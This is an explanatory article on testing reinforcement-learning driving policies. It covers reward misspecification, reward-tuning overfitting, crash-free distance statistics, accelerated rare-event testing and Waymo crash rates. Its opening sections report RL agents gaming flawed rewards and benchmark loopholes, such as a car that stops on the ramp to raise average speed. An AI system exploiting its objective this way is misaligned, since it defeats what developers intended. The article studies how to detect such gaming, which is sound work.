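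A developer also has to repeat the check whenever the policy becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a car to join a highway from an on-ramp. They wanted short journey times but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. With small networks, the car merged and slowed the traffic a little. With larger ones, it stopped on the ramp, because the many cars already on the highway could then keep their speed. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time, because the car never left the ramp.

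Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, including traffic and insulin dosing. With five of the rewards, more capable agents did worse at what the researchers wanted, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. So a reward that looks sound with a small prototype may fail with the full-sized network. The Tartu researchers suggest larger networks as one way to close the gap with Gigaflow, but larger networks might also find more ways around the stop line. However, Gigaflow's network was ten times the size of theirs and rarely ran red lights, so a larger network doesn't always make things worse.

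Using a benchmark's score as the training reward creates another kind of loophole. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three human-rated paths. It checks the plan only at three and five seconds and counts only the best match. A model could therefore plan a path that wanders between those two moments, or learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. For training, the researchers checked the path at every second from one to five and averaged over the rated paths, with weights that the model couldn't influence. They kept the original score for the final test. A separate measure is useful in any case, because researchers can't tell from a score with a loophole whether the policy is exploiting it.

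### Tuning the reward until the driving looks right

After finding bad behaviour, a developer may adjust a few reward weights, retrain, watch the result and repeat until the car drives well. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards worked this way. The method catches obvious disasters, which Knox and colleagues think may be why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published work.

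Knox and colleagues object that the reward can overfit, meaning that it may work only under the conditions in which the developer tuned it, including the test scenes, the learning algorithm and the length of training. They suspect that developers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the final policy more time to find loopholes than any of the trial policies had. Pan and colleagues saw something like this in a video game. With longer training, the score the agent was optimising and the score the researchers cared about both improved at first, but then the second score fell.

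Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) later tested the overfitting claim directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. They compared 5,196 reward functions, each made of four numbers. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking of the reward functions was largely unrelated to the old one.

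Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to write a reward for this task and choose an algorithm. Of these, 68% overfit their reward to their algorithm or its settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy didn't do the task. They found that the experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked, while a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. For example, if being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Similarly, a driving reward that gives points at every step for a large gap to other cars may make standing still the best policy.

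The grid is a toy problem, so these percentages are weak evidence about professional driving teams. But a driving reward often has ten or more terms, which presumably leaves more room for the same mistakes.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. A developer may tune shaping rewards by trial and error if they are separate from the true reward, because shaping guides how the agent learns and does not define what it should achieve. A developer may also change the true reward when watching the policy has changed their understanding of good driving, as long as the change only expresses that new understanding. The Tartu proposal seems to meet this standard, because it makes the reward measure what the researchers meant by running a red light. Raising the old penalty from 1 to 1.4 because the violations then disappear from ten test scenes would not meet it. After either kind of tuning,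 the developer should test the new policy in scenes that were not used for tuning.

### How many crash-free kilometres are enough

Suppose a policy has a small probability p of crashing in each kilometre, independently of the others. The probability that it drives n kilometres without a crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This equals 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. If the true crash rate were higher than 3/n, the policy would have less than a 5% chance of driving n kilometres without a crash. So after n crash-free kilometres, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

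To support a claim of at most one crash per 800,000 km, a policy has to drive 3 × 800,000 km, or 2.4 million km, without a single crash. That would take one car averaging 50 km/h five and a half years of non-stop driving. To support a claim of at most one death per 100 million miles, it has to drive 300 million miles without a death, which would take the same car about 1,100 years.

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a required distance of 275 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Driving that far would only put an upper limit on the rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, according to GlobalSpec's summary of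 the report, because that precision requires observing about 96 deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover that distance.

A crash during the test doesn't make the claim impossible to support, but it does make the test longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for up to ten fatal crashes and criticises earlier estimates for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The distances below use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events:

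| Events during the test | Distance for one crash per 800,000 km | Distance for one death per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 million km | 300 million miles |
| 1 | 3.8 million km | 474 million miles |
| 2 | 5.0 million km | 630 million miles |
| 5 | 8.4 million km | 1.05 billion miles |
| 10 | 13.6 million km | 1.7 billion miles |

Even a safe policy can fail the zero-crash test. A policy that crashes once per 800,000 km on average has a 5% chance of passing, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has about a 75% chance. A developer who expects a policy to be only somewhat safer than a human driver should plan a longer test that allows for a few crashes.

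Repeating the test weakens it by giving developers more chances to pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 versions of a policy, all with crash rates exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Retraining also produces a new policy, and the kilometres driven by the old policy are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Simulation makes it practical to drive the distance needed to measure a rare crash rate. The Gigaflow policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but in traffic made up of copies of itself. The rule of three bounds the crash rate for the traffic in the test, so how well that bound applies to real roads depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles them.

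### Testing with more hazards than usual

Importance sampling, which makes hazards more common and then weights the results, can shorten testing as well as speed up training. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a simple left turn across traffic. There were two cars, and the one under test followed its lane at constant speed. When the other drove normally, 1.7 turns in a million ended in a crash.

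The researchers trained a second network to control the other car and cause crashes, and weighted each step by how likely the other car's behaviour was in normal traffic. Crashes then happened in about 75% of episodes, and the estimated crash rate settled after about 1,000 episodes. By the rule of three (3 divided by the crash rate of 0.0000017), ordinary simulation would need 1,762,193 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

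However, the estimate was rough. Over five runs it was too high by an average of 1.08 crashes per million, and the runs varied by 2.88 per million, which is more than the true rate. A developer could conclude that crashes were closer to a few in a million than a few in a thousand, but couldn't distinguish a policy as safe as a human driver from one twice as safe.

A rival method in the same study failed in a more dangerous way. It caused crashes even more often, yet its estimate of the crash rate was practically zero in every run. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on some kinds of crash and missed the rest. If half of all crashes happen because the other car speeds up and half because it brakes unexpectedly, a search that learns only to make the other car speed up will find thousands of crashes, but its estimate will be half the true rate. Repeated runs will agree, so the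 estimate will look precise.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, built at the University of Michigan, that covers whole drives. At each moment, for each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make, the simulator multiplies its probability in normal traffic by the probability that it would lead to a crash. It adds up these products for each vehicle and picks the vehicle with the highest total. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves the others to drive normally.

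*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles in about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. That is roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. The test needs no access to the driving system's internals, so it should work the same way on a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

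The individual failures were at least as useful as the rate. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck after replanning its path to avoid a vehicle that was edging in, but only when the two were in a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed the bug. The car also didn't slow down for drivers who ignored its right of way, which caused several crashes. It stopped in the middle of one intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account.

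The simulator uses a model of a human driver to stand in for the car under test, so the test can miss weaknesses that people don't have. For example, a person would hardly react if a car in the next lane drifted slightly towards the line, so the simulator doesn't make such drifting more common. A learned policy, however, might respond by swerving into oncoming traffic. The swerve could still turn up by chance, since ordinary driving continues around the hazards, but if it is rare, it probably never will.

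The test also couldn't show how often Autoware fails to see other road users, because Liu and colleagues gave it the exact positions of all of them. They tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to match Michigan's crash statistics, so the simulated rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles should be close to the rate of 3.00 on real roads. The match doesn't prove that the simulated drivers behave realistically in other ways.

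Tests on a physical track avoid some of these problems but are much smaller. The Michigan team tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving in ten cases where a dummy car turned across its path or a dummy child crossed the road. The Tesla passed all ten. Even if the cases were a random sample of such situations, ten passes would show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence. The researchers present the tests as a demonstration of the method, not as a safety result.

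In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in a commercial self-driving system for lorries. A vehicle cut in front of the lorry while the simulator added errors to the lorry's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no crashes in 2,000 runs, which puts the crash rate in this scenario below 0.15%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose the errors, and 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a crash. Another method, which used a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators), caused nine crashes in 300 runs.

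Both methods picked errors in order to cause crashes, so neither figure estimates the lorry's crash rate. The diffusion model caused fewer crashes than the reinforcement learning agent but was arguably more informative, because its crashes were more varied and more likely to occur, while the agent kept repeating one pattern of errors. The lorry's brakes couldn't have prevented four of the diffusion model's nine crashes, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software. Both searches covered only errors in the position of the nearest vehicle, so they couldn't show what would happen if the lorry failed to detect a vehicle at all.

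A developer can reduce these risks by using several search methods with different assumptions and by running some ordinary simulation as well. The developer can also try the accelerated test on an older, worse policy whose crash rate is high enough to measure directly. If the accelerated estimate disagrees with the measured rate, the accelerated result for the new policy deserves little trust.

### Crash rates on real roads

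Crash rates measured in real traffic don't depend on a simulator's accuracy, and Waymo has now driven far enough to give a useful one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) summarises a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They were involved in 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places and years was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

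Chance can't explain a difference that large. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for Waymo's rate is roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 203 crashes.

Deciding which crashes to count creates more uncertainty. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met this standard. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

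Other researchers might choose different crashes to count, but they would have to count more than three times as many Waymo crashes to remove the difference. The comparison probably favors human drivers, because the Waymo figure includes every crash that a person should have reported, while the human figure includes only those that people did report. IIHS says about half of all crashes go unreported.

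Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had driven least, the rate was 4% higher. The smaller difference in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a police-reportable crash, according to Streetsblog USA (2026).

Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. A car that brakes needlessly tends to get hit from behind, so the second figure is some evidence that Waymo's cars don't achieve their safety by braking needlessly. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's own figures, which cover a different period, are similar. Its cars had 111 injury crashes, 83% fewer than the about 645 expected of human drivers, and 5 involved pedestrians, compared with an expected 66.

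The study can't establish a death rate. At the national average, human drivers would have caused about half a death in 50 million miles, so a total of zero or one would mean little. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles, still fewer than the 300 million needed under the rule of three, even with no deaths.

The results also do not apply to other companies. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but the others in the study did not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied. They also consider their method unsustainable, because the number of crash descriptions to read keeps growing as the fleets grow.

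For someone choosing a training method, the main limitation is that the rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles describes Waymo's whole system, including its sensors and safety checks. The direct way to measure how much reinforcement learning contributes would be to run two fleets that differ only in that stage of training. If leaving out reinforcement learning raised the crash rate by 10%, each fleet would have to drive about 650 million miles, 13 times the distance in the IIHS study, to distinguish the difference from chance. If leaving it out doubled the crash rate, about 10 million miles each would be enough, but the company would have to put passengers in cars it had reason to believe were less safe.
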